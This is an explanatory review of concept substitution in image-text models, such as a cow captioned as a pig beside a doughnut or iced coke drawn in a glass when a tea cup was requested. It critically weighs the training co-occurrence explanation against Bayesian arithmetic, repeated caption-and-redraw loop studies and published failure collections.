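# Concept substitution in multimodal models and the training co-occurrence explanation

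## What it means for a model to substitute one concept for another

Concept substitution is an error in which a multimodal model, which handles both images and text, replaces a concept in its input with another. Models can make this error when they describe images or generate them. The two standard examples come from overlapping research teams. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) show a system mistaking a cow beside a doughnut for a pig. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked image generators for "a tea cup of iced coke" and got iced coke in a glass.

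Both papers explain the error by training co-occurrence, meaning how often two concepts appear together in the image-caption pairs a model learned from. Iced coke usually comes in a glass, so the model draws a glass. The tea cup paper states this cause as fact. In the pig paper, Zhao and colleagues write more cautiously that the change happened "probably because pigs are more closely associated with doughnuts during training", and they report no count of either pair. They may well be right, but the claim is hard to test before settling what "more closely associated" means and how far any association could override a picture that shows a cow.

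### Substitution and its neighbours

If a model captions a picture of a cow beside a pink doughnut as "a pig beside a pink doughnut", the error is a substitution. The caption "a pink doughnut" would be an omission, and "a cow, a pink doughnut and a cup of coffee" would be an addition. "A pink cow beside a doughnut" attaches an attribute to the wrong object. An image generator can also blend the two objects, for example by drawing a ring-shaped animal with hooves.

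Researchers who study captions often use a coarser scheme. *PatchGate* (2026) names two faults, object hallucination (the caption mentions something the image does not support) and object omission. Under that scheme, the pig counts as two errors, a missing cow and a hallucinated pig, with no record that one replaced the other. Other hallucinations are pure additions. *Symbal* (2026) finds that captions from the model AyaVision-8B tend to mention a nonexistent vase when the scene contains a couch, and that a widely used set of machine-written captions does the same with printers when the scene contains a computer monitor. Co-occurrence is a natural guess there too, but evidence about additions only partly applies to substitutions, because the model can add a vase and still mention the couch, whereas it has to choose the pig over an animal that is in the picture.

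A caption alone may not show whether a model substituted one object for another or left one out and happened to add an unrelated one. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, used follow-up questions to tell the difference. When a recent model left out a relevant object, they pointed it to a nearby landmark and asked whether anything was there, and then what it was called. A model that found nothing had made a detection error. A model that gave the wrong name had made a recognition error, which is substitution as the term is used here. Gemini, for instance, took a lamp on a wall for a second gun. A model that named the object correctly had recognised it but not mentioned it. On their 200 images, half everyday photographs and half film stills, five models from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 had almost eliminated all of these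 errors. Substitution is therefore now rare in ordinary scenes, and the cases worth studying mostly involve odd pairings.

*Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "catastrophic neglect" for cases where an image generator leaves out a subject of the prompt, such as drawing the bowl but not the blue cat. It treats wrong attribute binding, such as making the bench yellow when the prompt gave that colour to something else, as a separate fault. Binding accuracy also depends on the attribute. In *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), human judges found the colours right in 93 to 97 percent of images from four newer generators and in 40 percent from the older SDXL, but no generator got much past 63 percent on shape or texture. *DOS* (Byun, Park and colleagues, 2025) examines a further fault, the blending of objects. On prompts chosen to be hard, it found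 mixed objects in 6.5 to 27.5 percent of SDXL's images, depending on the kind of prompt, and in 4 to 17.5 percent of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Such tallies can easily hide substitution. *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (2024) sorts the wrong images for two-object prompts into neglect (93.4 percent) and blended objects (the rest). A glass in place of a tea cup would have to count as neglect, because the tea cup is missing. Zhao and colleagues proposed a separate name in 2024, "latent concept misalignment", because earlier work had looked at two requested concepts encroaching on each other, whereas here a third, unrequested concept appears. In their typical case, the prompt names A (iced coke) and B (tea cup), A usually appears with C (glass) in the training data, and B and C are of the same kind but look very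 different. The cow example fits this pattern, with the doughnut as A and the pig as C. But this description has the explanation built in. If a case qualifies only when A goes with C in training, every qualifying case will seem to confirm the co-occurrence explanation. It is safer to define substitution by the model's input and output and leave the cause open.

Identifying a substitution requires a rule for when two concepts differ. In the 2025 experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a language model for this check and instructed it to treat a cat and a dog as different, but to treat a cat and a ragdoll cat, a cow and a bull, or a turtle and a tortoise as the same. Under a coarser rule that groups cups and glasses together as drinking vessels, the tea cup case would not be an error. Substitution rates from studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

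### Three kinds of model

An image-text encoder turns images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) so that matching pairs lie close together. The best-known one is OpenAI's CLIP. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) describes CLIP as one network for images and one for text, trained to pull each image toward its own caption and away from the other captions in the same batch. CLIP names an object by picking the closest match from a supplied list of captions, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a pig", rather than generating text. Because a single vector represents the whole image, a doughnut in the picture can shift the score for "cow". OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers who want to count concept pairs often use LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs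 built to resemble it.

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Many open models, including LLaVA, combine an image encoder (often CLIP's), a language model, and a connector that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. Developers then tune the connector and the language model on questions and answers about images. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each depends on the image and the preceding text. After "a doughnut next to a", for example, the next word depends on both the picture and the language prior, which is the set of probabilities the model would assign from text alone. The language model learned from a great deal of text without images, so any association between pigs and doughnuts could come partly from text that a count of image captions would miss.

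A text-to-image model works in the opposite direction. Chefer and colleagues describe the process for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise. During training, noise is added to a compressed version of a picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy version and the caption. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. CLIP's text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector. These vectors influence the image through cross-attention, in which each patch of the emerging picture distributes weights across the tokens, and a token's weight determines how much of its information the patch receives. Nothing ensures that every token gets a substantial weight from at least one patch, and the image will lack a cat if no patch attends to "cat".

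Large sets of good image-caption pairs are scarce, and Hayes and colleagues note that developers often train these generators on detailed captions written by a captioning model. If the captioning model mistakes a cow for a pig, the generator learns from that mistake. Word counts in such captions therefore partly reflect the captioning model's tendencies.

### What "more closely associated" could mean

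There are at least three ways to put a number on an association. The joint count is the number of captions that mention both concepts. The conditional probability is the share of captions with one concept that also mention the other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the joint frequency with what chance would give:

PMI(a, b) = log2 [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

A PMI of zero means the pair appears as often as it would if the two concepts were independent, and each additional bit means twice as often. The usual reference for PMI in the study of words is Church and Hanks (1990), *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. Qu and Xie use PMI for image captions because a rare pair often consists of rare words, and a raw pair count cannot separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of the words.

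Now take an invented collection of 1,000,000 captions, of which 1,000 mention a doughnut.

| | Captions | With doughnut | Share of doughnut captions | Expected by chance | PMI with doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 2,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 2 | 2 bits |
| Cow | 5,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 5 | 1 bit |

Even with the full training data, whether pigs or cows are "more closely associated" with doughnuts depends on the measure. By PMI it is pigs, which appear with doughnuts four times as often as chance predicts, compared with twice for cows. It is also pigs by the probability of a doughnut given the animal, since 0.4 percent of pig captions mention a doughnut and only 0.2 percent of cow captions do. But cows have the higher joint count with doughnuts, and therefore also the higher probability given a doughnut.

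PMI is also unreliable for rare concepts. Suppose alpacas appear in ten of the captions, once with a doughnut. We would expect 0.01 such captions by chance, so that one caption gives a PMI of about 6.6 bits, far above the pig's. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in matching captions with images, where PMI inflates the scores of rare texts.

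### How much a prior can do against a picture

The co-occurrence explanation is at bottom a claim about how expectations combine with evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the standard for that:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the animal is a pig rather than a cow, given only that there is a doughnut. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the animal's appearance if it is a pig, divided by the probability of that appearance if it is a cow. Lin and colleagues treat captioning similarly, taking the probability of a caption given an image to be proportional to the caption's prior probability times the probability of the image given the caption. A common caption can therefore score higher than a correct one. In their example, "people are cooking in a kitchen" scores slightly higher than the correct "people are posing in a kitchen", because people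 often cook in kitchens.

For a model that uses its training data well, the conditional probability of each animal given a doughnut should therefore matter most, because the ratio of these probabilities gives the prior odds. In the invented collection, the pig-to-cow odds are 8 to 10, or 0.8:1, slightly in favour of the cow. The PMI values give 2:1 in favour of the pig only because PMI removes the effect of how common each animal is. Multiplying by the ratio of pigs to cows (2,000 to 5,000, or 0.4:1) gives 0.8:1 again. The pig's higher PMI would explain the error only if models did not account for cows being more common.

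Suppose, though, that the prior does favour the pig, by, say, 3:1. If the animal in the picture looks twice as much like a cow as like a pig, the posterior odds are 3 × 1/2, or 1.5:1 in favour of the pig, and the model still outputs "pig". If it looks 100 times more like a cow, the odds fall to 0.03:1 and the model outputs "cow". A prior of this size can change the output when the animal is small or badly drawn, but it should not make the model output "pig" for a clear photograph of a cow.

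In the close case, "pig" is the more likely answer, correct 60 percent of the time. A model that answers this way will make some substitutions even when its reasoning is sound. Its reasoning is at fault if it gives the prior more weight than the data warrant, and there is some evidence that models do this. Lin and colleagues found that partly removing the language prior could improve accuracy even on the models' own training data, where the prior should have been right, and concluded that the models had learned biased estimates. But even an overweighted prior may not outweigh a clear picture. If the model counts the 3:1 prior twice, it becomes 9:1, and an animal that looks 100 times more like a cow is still labelled a cow, because the odds of a pig are only 0.09:1. For the model to answer "pig" when the picture clearly shows a cow, the prior must be very lopsided or very heavily overweighted,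 or the model must lose much of what the picture shows. Caption counts are evidence only about how lopsided the prior is.

### When the evidence is a word

In image generation, the evidence for the tea cup comes from the prompt rather than from a picture. Bayes' rule still applies, so the probability of an image given the prompt is proportional to how common such an image is times how probable the prompt is as a caption for it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this split to explain how a prompt steers each step of the noise removal. Suppose pictures of iced coke in a glass outnumber pictures of it in a tea cup by 1,000 to 1, and "a tea cup of iced coke" is 10,000 times more probable as a caption for the tea cup than for the glass. Both numbers are invented, but neither seems unreasonable, and together they favor the tea cup by 10 to 1. The rarity of coke in tea cups is therefore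 not enough to explain why the tea cup is missing from the generated image.

Generators also have a guidance setting that controls the prompt's influence. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes how to strengthen the prompt using the diffusion model itself as an implicit classifier. Settings above 1 amplify the prompt's evidence but usually reduce variety. Byun and colleagues give the default settings as 5 for SDXL and 7 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Very roughly, a setting of 5 raises the likelihood ratio to the fifth power, so a 10:1 preference for the tea cup becomes 100,000:1 and outweighs the 1,000:1 prior. The arithmetic is loose, because guidance acts at every noise level and the implicit classifier may not be a good one. Even so, it is hard to see how the glass could keep appearing if the words "tea cup" had anything like their proper effect. The co-occurrence explanation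 is therefore incomplete without a reason why those words fail to bind to the image.

Several mechanisms could explain substitution. In CLIP's text encoder, information from earlier words leaks into the vectors of later ones, and Byun and colleagues trace both missing and mixed objects partly to this. Cross-attention can also skip a word. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TILT*, point to the learned distribution itself, in which images that fit the whole prompt overlap with images that fit just one of its concepts. When they gave SDXL prompts of the form "a [animal] and a [object]", a significant portion of the images showed only one of the two clearly. Similarly, a picture of a glass of iced coke fits "iced coke", so a generator that produces it has in effect satisfied only half the prompt. Co-occurrence plays a role in this account because images of iced coke in the training data tend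 to include a glass.

The tea cup case also differs from the cow's because a drink has to sit in something, so when the tea cup is missing, another vessel must appear. Co-occurrence easily explains why that vessel is a glass, but the loss of the tea cup is a separate event and might have a separate cause. *Follow the Flow* (2025) examined items that generators leave out and found that the text encoder had represented most of them correctly, so the failure probably arose in the part that generates the image. One reason it suggests is that this part may not have learned what the item looks like. That is very unlikely for a tea cup, but possible for a tea cup with coke in it.

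## Repeated captioning and redrawing in deployed systems

Zhao and colleagues found the cow that became a pig with what they call a telephone game, in which a system draws a scene, describes its own drawing, draws again from that description, and so on. They designed the game for commercial systems, whose weights and training data outsiders cannot inspect. They assume that these systems have a "preference bias". When describing a picture, a system tends to drop concepts that it connects only weakly with the rest of the scene, and when drawing from text, it tends to shift toward combinations that it connects strongly. These shifts may be hard to see in a single round, but they add up, so Zhao and colleagues treat the survival of a pair of concepts as a measure of how strongly the system connects them. They also assume that the connections come from training, with common combinations becoming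 strong and rare ones staying weak. This last assumption is the co-occurrence explanation, which the game does not test.

### How the game works

A game starts with two concepts, such as a cow and a doughnut. A language model writes a short description of a scene that contains both. It is told to specify a pure white background, leave out detail and atmosphere, and just put the two things next to each other if they differ greatly in size. An image generator draws the scene. A vision-language model then describes the drawing in one paragraph, but it is told to include everything, down to materials, lighting and mood. Its description becomes the prompt for the next drawing. After each round, a language model reads the description and decides whether the original concepts are still there.

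In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and DALL-E 3 drew the pictures. Zhao and colleagues also tested systems from StepFun and Qwen, and tried some examples in the web version of the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in March 2025. These systems are old by late 2026 standards, and newer systems may fail at different rates.

The concepts come from Telescope, a dataset that Zhao and colleagues built from 150 common visual concepts. Pairing every concept with every other gives 150 × 149 / 2 = 11,175 side-by-side pairs. Another 450 entries, which they call complex patterns, show each concept once on a television screen, once painted in the style of Van Gogh, and once made out of wood. Because of cost, they repeatedly captioned and redrew only the 450 complex patterns and a sample of 400 side-by-side pairs, spread evenly from the least similar concepts to the most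 similar.

The score for a pair is

F(A, B) = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ(A, B) ] / (r × n)

where r is the number of games, n is the number of rounds in each game, and Iᵢⱼ is 1 if the description from round j of game i contains both concepts and 0 if it does not. For the 400 pairs they played three games of five rounds, so F is a count out of 15. Suppose the cow and the doughnut both last all five rounds of one game, three rounds of another and one round of the third. F is then (5 + 3 + 1) / 15 = 0.6. The score would be the same if the pair had lasted exactly three rounds every time, and also if the cow had simply gone missing instead of becoming a pig. F measures loss, and substitution is only one kind of loss.

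Zhao and colleagues call F the "co-occurrence frequency", which is easy to confuse with training co-occurrence. "Output co-occurrence frequency" is a clearer name, because F counts only descriptions that the system under test produced, not training captions.

### Which pairs lasted

Of the 400 pairs, 246 (61.5 percent) lost a concept at least once, which Zhao and colleagues call a crash. Each pair goes through 15 rounds, so even a 6 percent chance of loss per round would produce a crash rate of about 60 percent.

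The cow became a pig when the system described a picture, and in another game a cherry became a balloon when the system drew one. Zhao and colleagues present both as shifts toward stronger connections, but appearance could also explain the balloon, since cherries and balloons are both round and shiny and hang from a thin stalk or string. Appearance could also explain why a dog on a television gradually became a dog in a frame in GPT-4o's image generator. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system connects dogs more strongly with frames than with televisions, but in a still picture, a television showing a dog is a rectangular border around an image of a dog. Once a description calls that border a frame, the next drawing will show a frame, because nothing in the text indicates a television.

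Losses were common in two of the three complex patterns:

| Pattern | Crash ratio | Concepts out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh style | 0.767 | 115 |
| Television screen | 0.740 | 111 |
| Made of wood | 0.560 | 84 |
| Television screen, with "cartoon style" added | 0.427 | 64 |

Zhao and colleagues think the system's training data contained too few scenes of things on television screens for it to generalise from them. That explanation is less plausible for Van Gogh, whose paintings are among the most reproduced in the world. A more important factor may be that a captioner can describe swirling brushstrokes without naming the painter, so the language model evaluating the description has to judge whether it still indicates Van Gogh.

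The last row is the most interesting because it comes from an intervention. Adding "cartoon style" to the television scenes cut the number of crashes from 111 to 64, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues call such an addition a bridge between two weakly connected concepts. They tried several, including "advertising format", on the same 150 concepts and reported the one that worked, so the gain is probably slightly inflated. It fits the co-occurrence explanation, since televisions often show cartoons. But a cartoon dog is also easier to recognise as something on a screen, whereas a realistic dog could look as if it were standing behind a border. Adding an unrelated phrase of the same length would have shown how much of the gain came from the link between cartoons and televisions. The intervention also changed only the prompt, not the training data.

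### Loss without a strange neighbour

Concepts also disappeared in games where an association between two different requested concepts could not be the cause. In preliminary five-round games, concepts vanished or turned into something else in 26.4 percent of cases with a single concept and 24.4 percent with two identical concepts. Zhao and colleagues cite these figures as a sign of how biased the systems are, and suggest that irrelevant new concepts may have pushed out the old ones.

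The difference between the 26.4 percent loss rate for single concepts and the 61.5 percent rate for pairs does not measure the effect of pairing, because a pair has two concepts to lose and had three games in which to lose them. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the 26.4 percent is a rate per game or covers several games. If it is per game, and each concept in a pair is as likely to be lost as it would be alone, the chance of losing at least one of the two is 1 − 0.736² = 46 percent in one game and 1 − 0.736⁶ = 84 percent over three. The observed 61.5 percent would then be lower than expected, with no sign that pairing did any harm. (The 84 percent is probably too high, because the same concepts will tend to be lost in all three games.) If the 26.4 percent already covers three games, the expected rate for pairs is 46 percent, and pairing would account for roughly 15 points. The published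 numbers are compatible with either reading. A test to distinguish them would play each concept alone, under exactly the same rules, and compare its losses with those of its pairs.

The correlations have a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues tested whether F simply reflects how similar two concepts are by correlating it with semantic similarity, computed with CLIP (0.046), and visual similarity, computed with the image classifier ResNet-50 (−0.178). They used only the 246 pairs that crashed and left out the 154 with a perfect score, since a longer game might have made those crash too. That is a fair concern, but leaving them out removes the stable end of the scale, which usually weakens a correlation.

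With 246 pairs, a correlation of 0.046 is indistinguishable from zero. A correlation of −0.178 is small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation, but is unlikely to be chance. It means that concepts that look alike were slightly more likely to be lost, as one would expect if the systems sometimes merge or confuse similar shapes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that similarity does not explain the connections, which seems right. But this does not imply that training co-occurrence explains them, and the researchers had no training counts to correlate with F.

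Their comparison between systems fits the co-occurrence explanation better. The scores from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen correlated with each other at 0.475 to 0.506. Perhaps the three systems learned similar associations from similar data, but they could also agree because some concepts are hard for every system. If every system tends to lose the cherry whatever it is paired with, the scores for all 149 cherry pairs will shift in the same direction across systems, which raises the correlations even if no system has learned anything about pairs. Subtracting each concept's average score before comparing the systems would be an easy way to check this.

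### Which step lost the cow

The change from cow to pig looks less like a captioning error given that, as Zhao and colleagues mention, the redrawn animal already resembled both. They use it to illustrate how a change can be hard to see after one round. If the image fits both labels equally well, even a weak prior will decide between them, and "pig" may have been a reasonable description of a bad drawing. The question is then why the generator drew a cow that looked like a pig. An association between pigs and doughnuts may be the cause, or the generator may have applied the pink of an iced doughnut to the cow, giving the right object the wrong attribute.

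F cannot show whether an error came from the drawing or the captioning, because the judge reads only the descriptions. If DALL-E 3 draws a perfect cherry and GPT-4o fails to mention it, the pair gets the same score as if DALL-E 3 had never drawn the cherry. Zhao and colleagues also do not report checking the judge's verdicts against human ones. Because the test is so strict, even a small error rate would noticeably increase the number of crashes.

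For more direct evidence, they used CLIP to compare a picture of a cow and a doughnut with different texts, and it placed the picture closer to "pig and doughnut". For image generation, where they had earlier named the error latent concept misalignment, CLIP placed the text "a cup of iced coke" closer to a scene with a glass. They write that the reason in both cases is "probably" a closer association during training. One picture and one phrase can only illustrate this explanation. The phrase is also a poor choice, because it no longer mentions a tea cup, and a glass is a normal way to serve iced coke. For the cow, the obvious control is the same picture without the doughnut. If CLIP still placed that picture closer to "pig", the doughnut would not be the cause. Even a clean result would not prove much about GPT-4o or DALL-E 3, and CLIP similarity is weak evidence of what a model recognises.

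Zhao and colleagues asked two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, why the pair of a cow and a can of coke had remained stable. The models answered that milk and coke share the drinks aisle and that cows appear on milk cartons. However, the prompt had already stated that the pair was stable and asked why the two concepts "are closely related". A capable language model could probably explain the opposite result just as well. The descriptions suggest a simpler reason, which is that the scene contained a gigantic red can with the Coca-Cola logo on it, which is hard to mistake for anything else. They also show that F can miss changes in appearance. Between one description and the next, the cow's coat went from a clean sheen to something "almost plasticine", and the round still counted as a success.

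Other loop studies support the suspicion that bad drawings cause many of the wrong captions. *The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested seven systems, most of them unified models, which both describe and draw. In one loop a baseball bat became a spoon, and the researchers attribute this type of error to unclear drawings that the model then misidentified. When people rated single steps, the systems generally described better than they drew. The best system, BAGEL, combined a good description with a bad drawing in 10 percent of samples and never combined a bad description with a good drawing.

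In *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had six unified models describe an image, redraw it from the description, and answer questions about the original using only the redrawn version. They then replaced either the captioning step or the drawing step with a stronger outside model. For questions about text in images, a stronger image generator raised accuracy by 12 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model, while a stronger captioner changed it by −3 to +2 points. For mathematical questions about diagrams and charts, the stronger generator added 0 to 14 points, and the stronger captioner again made little difference.

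Captioning can still cause much of the error. OmniGen2, one of the six models, answered 79 percent of the text questions correctly from the original images, 60 percent from its own captions and 57 percent from the redrawn images, so most of its loss occurred before it drew anything. The questions also concern lettering and charts, which are especially hard to draw, so the generator may cause a smaller share of the errors with easier subjects such as a cow. Still, wrong words in a loop often come from the generator rather than the captioning model.

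### Where longer loops end up

If systems drift toward what they have seen most, longer loops should make the drift obvious. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran loops of 100 rounds, with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) generating images and LLaVA captioning them. They used a search algorithm to find 100 very different starting prompts and ran each at seven temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the captioner picks its words. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, passed through a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. Across all 700 runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and urban night scenes.

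The number 12 is tentative because it depends on how a clustering method divides the endpoints. The same method found roughly 15 to 20 groups when applied to one temperature at a time. The convergence itself looks solid, since it appeared at every temperature and in all 16 combinations of four generators and four captioners.

The cause is less clear. Hintze and colleagues write that the themes "likely" reflect regularities in the training data, perhaps too much stock photography and tourist imagery. Milton's press article, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, quotes Hintze as attributing the results "to a large degree" to "a bias in the dataset". The researchers did not examine the dataset, but they did tell LLaVA to describe every picture "in vivid, artistic terms" and in at most 50 words. After a hundred repetitions of that instruction, a storm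 around the lighthouse is not very surprising. The word limit also matters, as Hintze and colleagues acknowledge, because details that do not fit are permanently lost.

Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) did not find this convergence in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which used the models that Zhao and colleagues mainly used. They started from 60 photographs and ran GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 for 40 rounds. The images moved away from the originals without settling on anything in particular. The shorter runs might account for some of the difference, although the loops of Hintze and colleagues had reached a steady pace after about 20 rounds. The results also varied with the kind of photograph and the models' configuration, including whether DALL-E 3 was set to its "vivid" or "natural" style.

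One of their examples does not fit the co-occurrence explanation well. It began with a child playing with a frisbee on a beach, presumably a very common combination in image collections. The child had disappeared by the fifth generation. By the tenth, the image showed people in long cloaks under a sky full of interconnected shapes, and by the nineteenth they were standing beneath a cosmic mandala. A single run is weak evidence, but it shows that these two models can lose a concept within five generations even when the concept suits its surroundings.

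*Learning How To Ask* (2024) offers a simple explanation for this. A text leaves most of a picture open, so the generator has to invent the rest, and the next description treats the inventions as part of the scene. With the prompt "a happy day", for example, each new picture can add details that are consistent with the text, so the scene keeps changing even though no step is wrong. The instructions of Zhao and colleagues seem likely to produce this effect, since they begin with a bare scene and then ask for a description of everything, including the atmosphere. In *Learning How To Ask*, loops that began with an image stayed much closer to it, but Conde and colleagues began with photographs and still ended up with mandalas, so a starting image does not always help.

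How fast a loop drifts depends heavily on the system. Mollah and colleagues measured how similar the later descriptions remained to the starting text. BAGEL ended at about 0.65, while VILA-U, another unified model, fell below 0.40. The researchers also noticed that a realistic picture could turn into a cartoon, particularly when the objects made a rare pair, such as a horse on a keyboard. This observation ties drift to unusual pairings more directly than any other in these other loop studies, but it comes from looking at examples and involves a change of style, which can happen while the horse remains in the picture.

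Hintze and colleagues tested whether the captioner or the generator mattered more for drift, and their result looks like the opposite of the swapping results. The choice of captioner explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how far the description moved from one round to the next, and the choice of generator explained only 0.2 percent. About 85 percent of the variation was unrelated to the choice of either model. But a captioner that often rephrases will score high on this measure even if it makes no mistakes, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured whether the information was still there.

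### What a loop can reveal about a prior

Theory gives good reason to think that loops reveal a system's expectations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish about chains of learners, in which each learns from the previous one's data and then produces data for the next. If all of them reason by Bayes' rule, the chain converges to the prior they share, whatever data the first one saw. Applied to the telephone game, this would mean that a long enough loop produces "pig" about as often as the system expects to find a pig beside a doughnut.

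Five rounds are too few to measure a system's long-run preference. If the animal can only be a cow or a pig, and in each round a cow becomes a pig with probability a and a pig becomes a cow with probability b, then in the long run the animal will be a pig in a / (a + b) of the rounds. That fraction is two thirds when a is 2 percent and b is 1 percent, and also when a is 20 percent and b is 10 percent. But a cow has a 90 percent chance of lasting five rounds in the first system (0.98⁵) and only a 33 percent chance in the second (0.8⁵). The second system is much worse at preserving the animal, although both have the same long-run preference for pigs.

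F comes from short games, so it depends mostly on a, the rate at which information is lost. A blurry drawing or a careless caption would lower F, just as a strong preference for pigs would. The results of long loops reflect the preference more closely, but the proof assumes that the learners share a prior, and a captioner and a separately trained generator may not. A loop that seems settled can also still change. When Hintze and colleagues ran some loops for up to 1,000 rounds, a motif sometimes lasted hundreds of rounds before another suddenly replaced it.

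A system's prior that pigs appear beside doughnuts may come from sources other than caption counts, such as text it was trained on without images, later tuning toward pictures that people like, or the wording of the task instructions. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found that people in repeatedly captioned and redrawn pictures drifted toward looking younger, and in scenes of emotion also toward looking more female. They note that measuring drift only describes it, so they also mapped which parts of the image the captioner relied on. For some answers, it relied on the hair or the background when the face or body should have mattered. This is some evidence of how the captioner goes wrong, but it does not trace this reliance to the training data.

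Testing whether training data causes the drift requires changing the data and seeing whether the drift changes too. Hintze and colleagues propose training models on different collections and checking whether the loops end in different places. That would be expensive. A cheaper first step would be to choose concept pairs whose co-occurrence counts are known from a public collection, then repeatedly caption and redraw each pair, and each concept alone, with an open model trained on that collection. If rare pairs lose more than the results for their separate concepts would predict, training co-occurrence could explain the extra loss. Zhao and colleagues left simple open systems out of their main experiments because they considered these systems too weak and their text inputs too short. Mollah and colleagues have since kept BAGEL's descriptions fairly stable over many rounds, so weakness is no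 longer much of an obstacle.

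## Unusual pairings requested from image generators

The co-occurrence explanation for image generators comes from *Lost in Translation*, by Zhao and colleagues, in which three 2023 systems (Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and SDXL) all drew a glass when asked for a tea cup. The paper worked back from failed images to an explanation. A direct test would start from the training captions, pick some rare pairs and some common ones, and only then look at the images.

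### Collecting the failures

The researchers searched LAION-2B-en, a public collection of image-caption pairs, and a collection of Midjourney users' prompts and images for combinations that image generators seemed likely to get wrong. They picked 50 pairs that the generators did get wrong and sorted them into eight patterns. Four fitted latent concept misalignment: a drink in the wrong container, a local dish in a foreign place, mismatched clothes, and an animal in the wrong habitat.

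To get more pairs, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 some pairs that image generators had failed to draw and some they had drawn correctly, and asked for more of the first kind. They ended up with 499 pairs that the generators could not draw from a prompt naming only the two concepts. GPT-3.5 then wrote five fuller prompts for each pair, such as "Ice coke poured into a tea cup", and the generators made four images from each prompt, or 9,980 in total. People checked every image and found that for 272 pairs (55 percent), none of the 20 images was correct. The researchers classified 173 of these pairs as latent concept misalignment and attributed the other 99 to familiar problems, such as two requested objects encroaching on each other.

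The generators produced at least one correct image for each of the remaining 227 pairs, or 45 percent, when given fuller wording and 20 attempts. Zhao and colleagues write that simple prompt engineering does not easily fix the problem, which is true of the other 272 pairs. But if the generators had failed on the 227 because they had never seen anything like them, new wording should not have helped much.

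GPT-3.5 also helped to invent new patterns and to blend old ones. One blend combined drinks in the wrong container with jewelry in the wrong storage, which gave requests such as coffee in a fish tank and a diamond ring in a soda can. Zhao and colleagues list six new patterns and twelve blends. In the new patterns, 63 of 90 pairs failed in all 20 images, as did 134 of 180 pairs in the blends. The failure rate rose from 55 percent to 70 percent for the new patterns and 74 percent for the blends as the pairings became more absurd.

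That seems to support the co-occurrence explanation, since absurd pairings are presumably also rarer in the training data, but the researchers were also getting better at finding failures. GPT-3.5's suggestions for the new patterns had not worked as hoped, so they asked it only for lists, such as the least likely places to keep a pearl necklace, and used their experience of what generators get wrong to combine the items themselves. Some of the requests are also close to impossible, because an accurate picture of a diamond ring inside a soda can would show only the can.

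### Pairs chosen because they fail

Zhao and colleagues report that their baseline generator, SDXL, failed completely on all 173 pairs. They had selected the pairs for failing in all 20 images, so this result was guaranteed. It doesn't show how often odd pairings fail in general, and there was no comparison set of ordinary pairs.

They took no counts from training data either. Their prompt for new patterns told GPT-3.5 the hypothesis, asking for combinations that "almost never appear in the text-to-image training dataset". GPT-3.5 could not look this up, so it could only go by what sounds odd. The prompt for the 499 pairs asked only for drinks in unconventional containers, but it still steered GPT-3.5 toward odd pairs. A collection made this way will consist mostly of odd pairs, whatever causes the failures.

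Some of the examples in that request had worked, so they provide a small accidental test of the co-occurrence explanation. A mojito failed in a highball glass, its usual glass in bars, but worked in a pint glass. An iced latte in a soda can failed, but an iced mocha in a soda can worked. A smoothie in a tea cup also worked, although smoothies, like iced coke, usually come in a glass. These labels may be unreliable, since people can disagree about whether a tall glass is a highball. If they are right, co-occurrence is a poor guide to which odd pairings will fail.

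Visibility is another possible cause. A glass shows the coke, bubbles and ice, while a porcelain cup hides most of them, and from above the drink could pass for black coffee. Generators may therefore produce a glass because it makes "iced coke" recognisable, apart from any effect of training co-occurrence. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in two automatic scores, one based on CLIP and one on a model of human preferences. On both, correct pictures of coke in a tea cup scored much lower as matches for "iced coke" than pictures of coke in a transparent glass, which the researchers attributed to the cup's material.

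The effects of visibility and co-occurrence are hard to separate because photographers prefer containers that show the drink. It would help to compare requests for coke in a paper cup, which is common but hides the drink, with requests for coke in a glass vase, which is rare but shows it. The existing examples do not separate the two effects, since cold brew in a wine glass worked and coffee in a champagne flute failed, although both pairings are odd and both containers are transparent.

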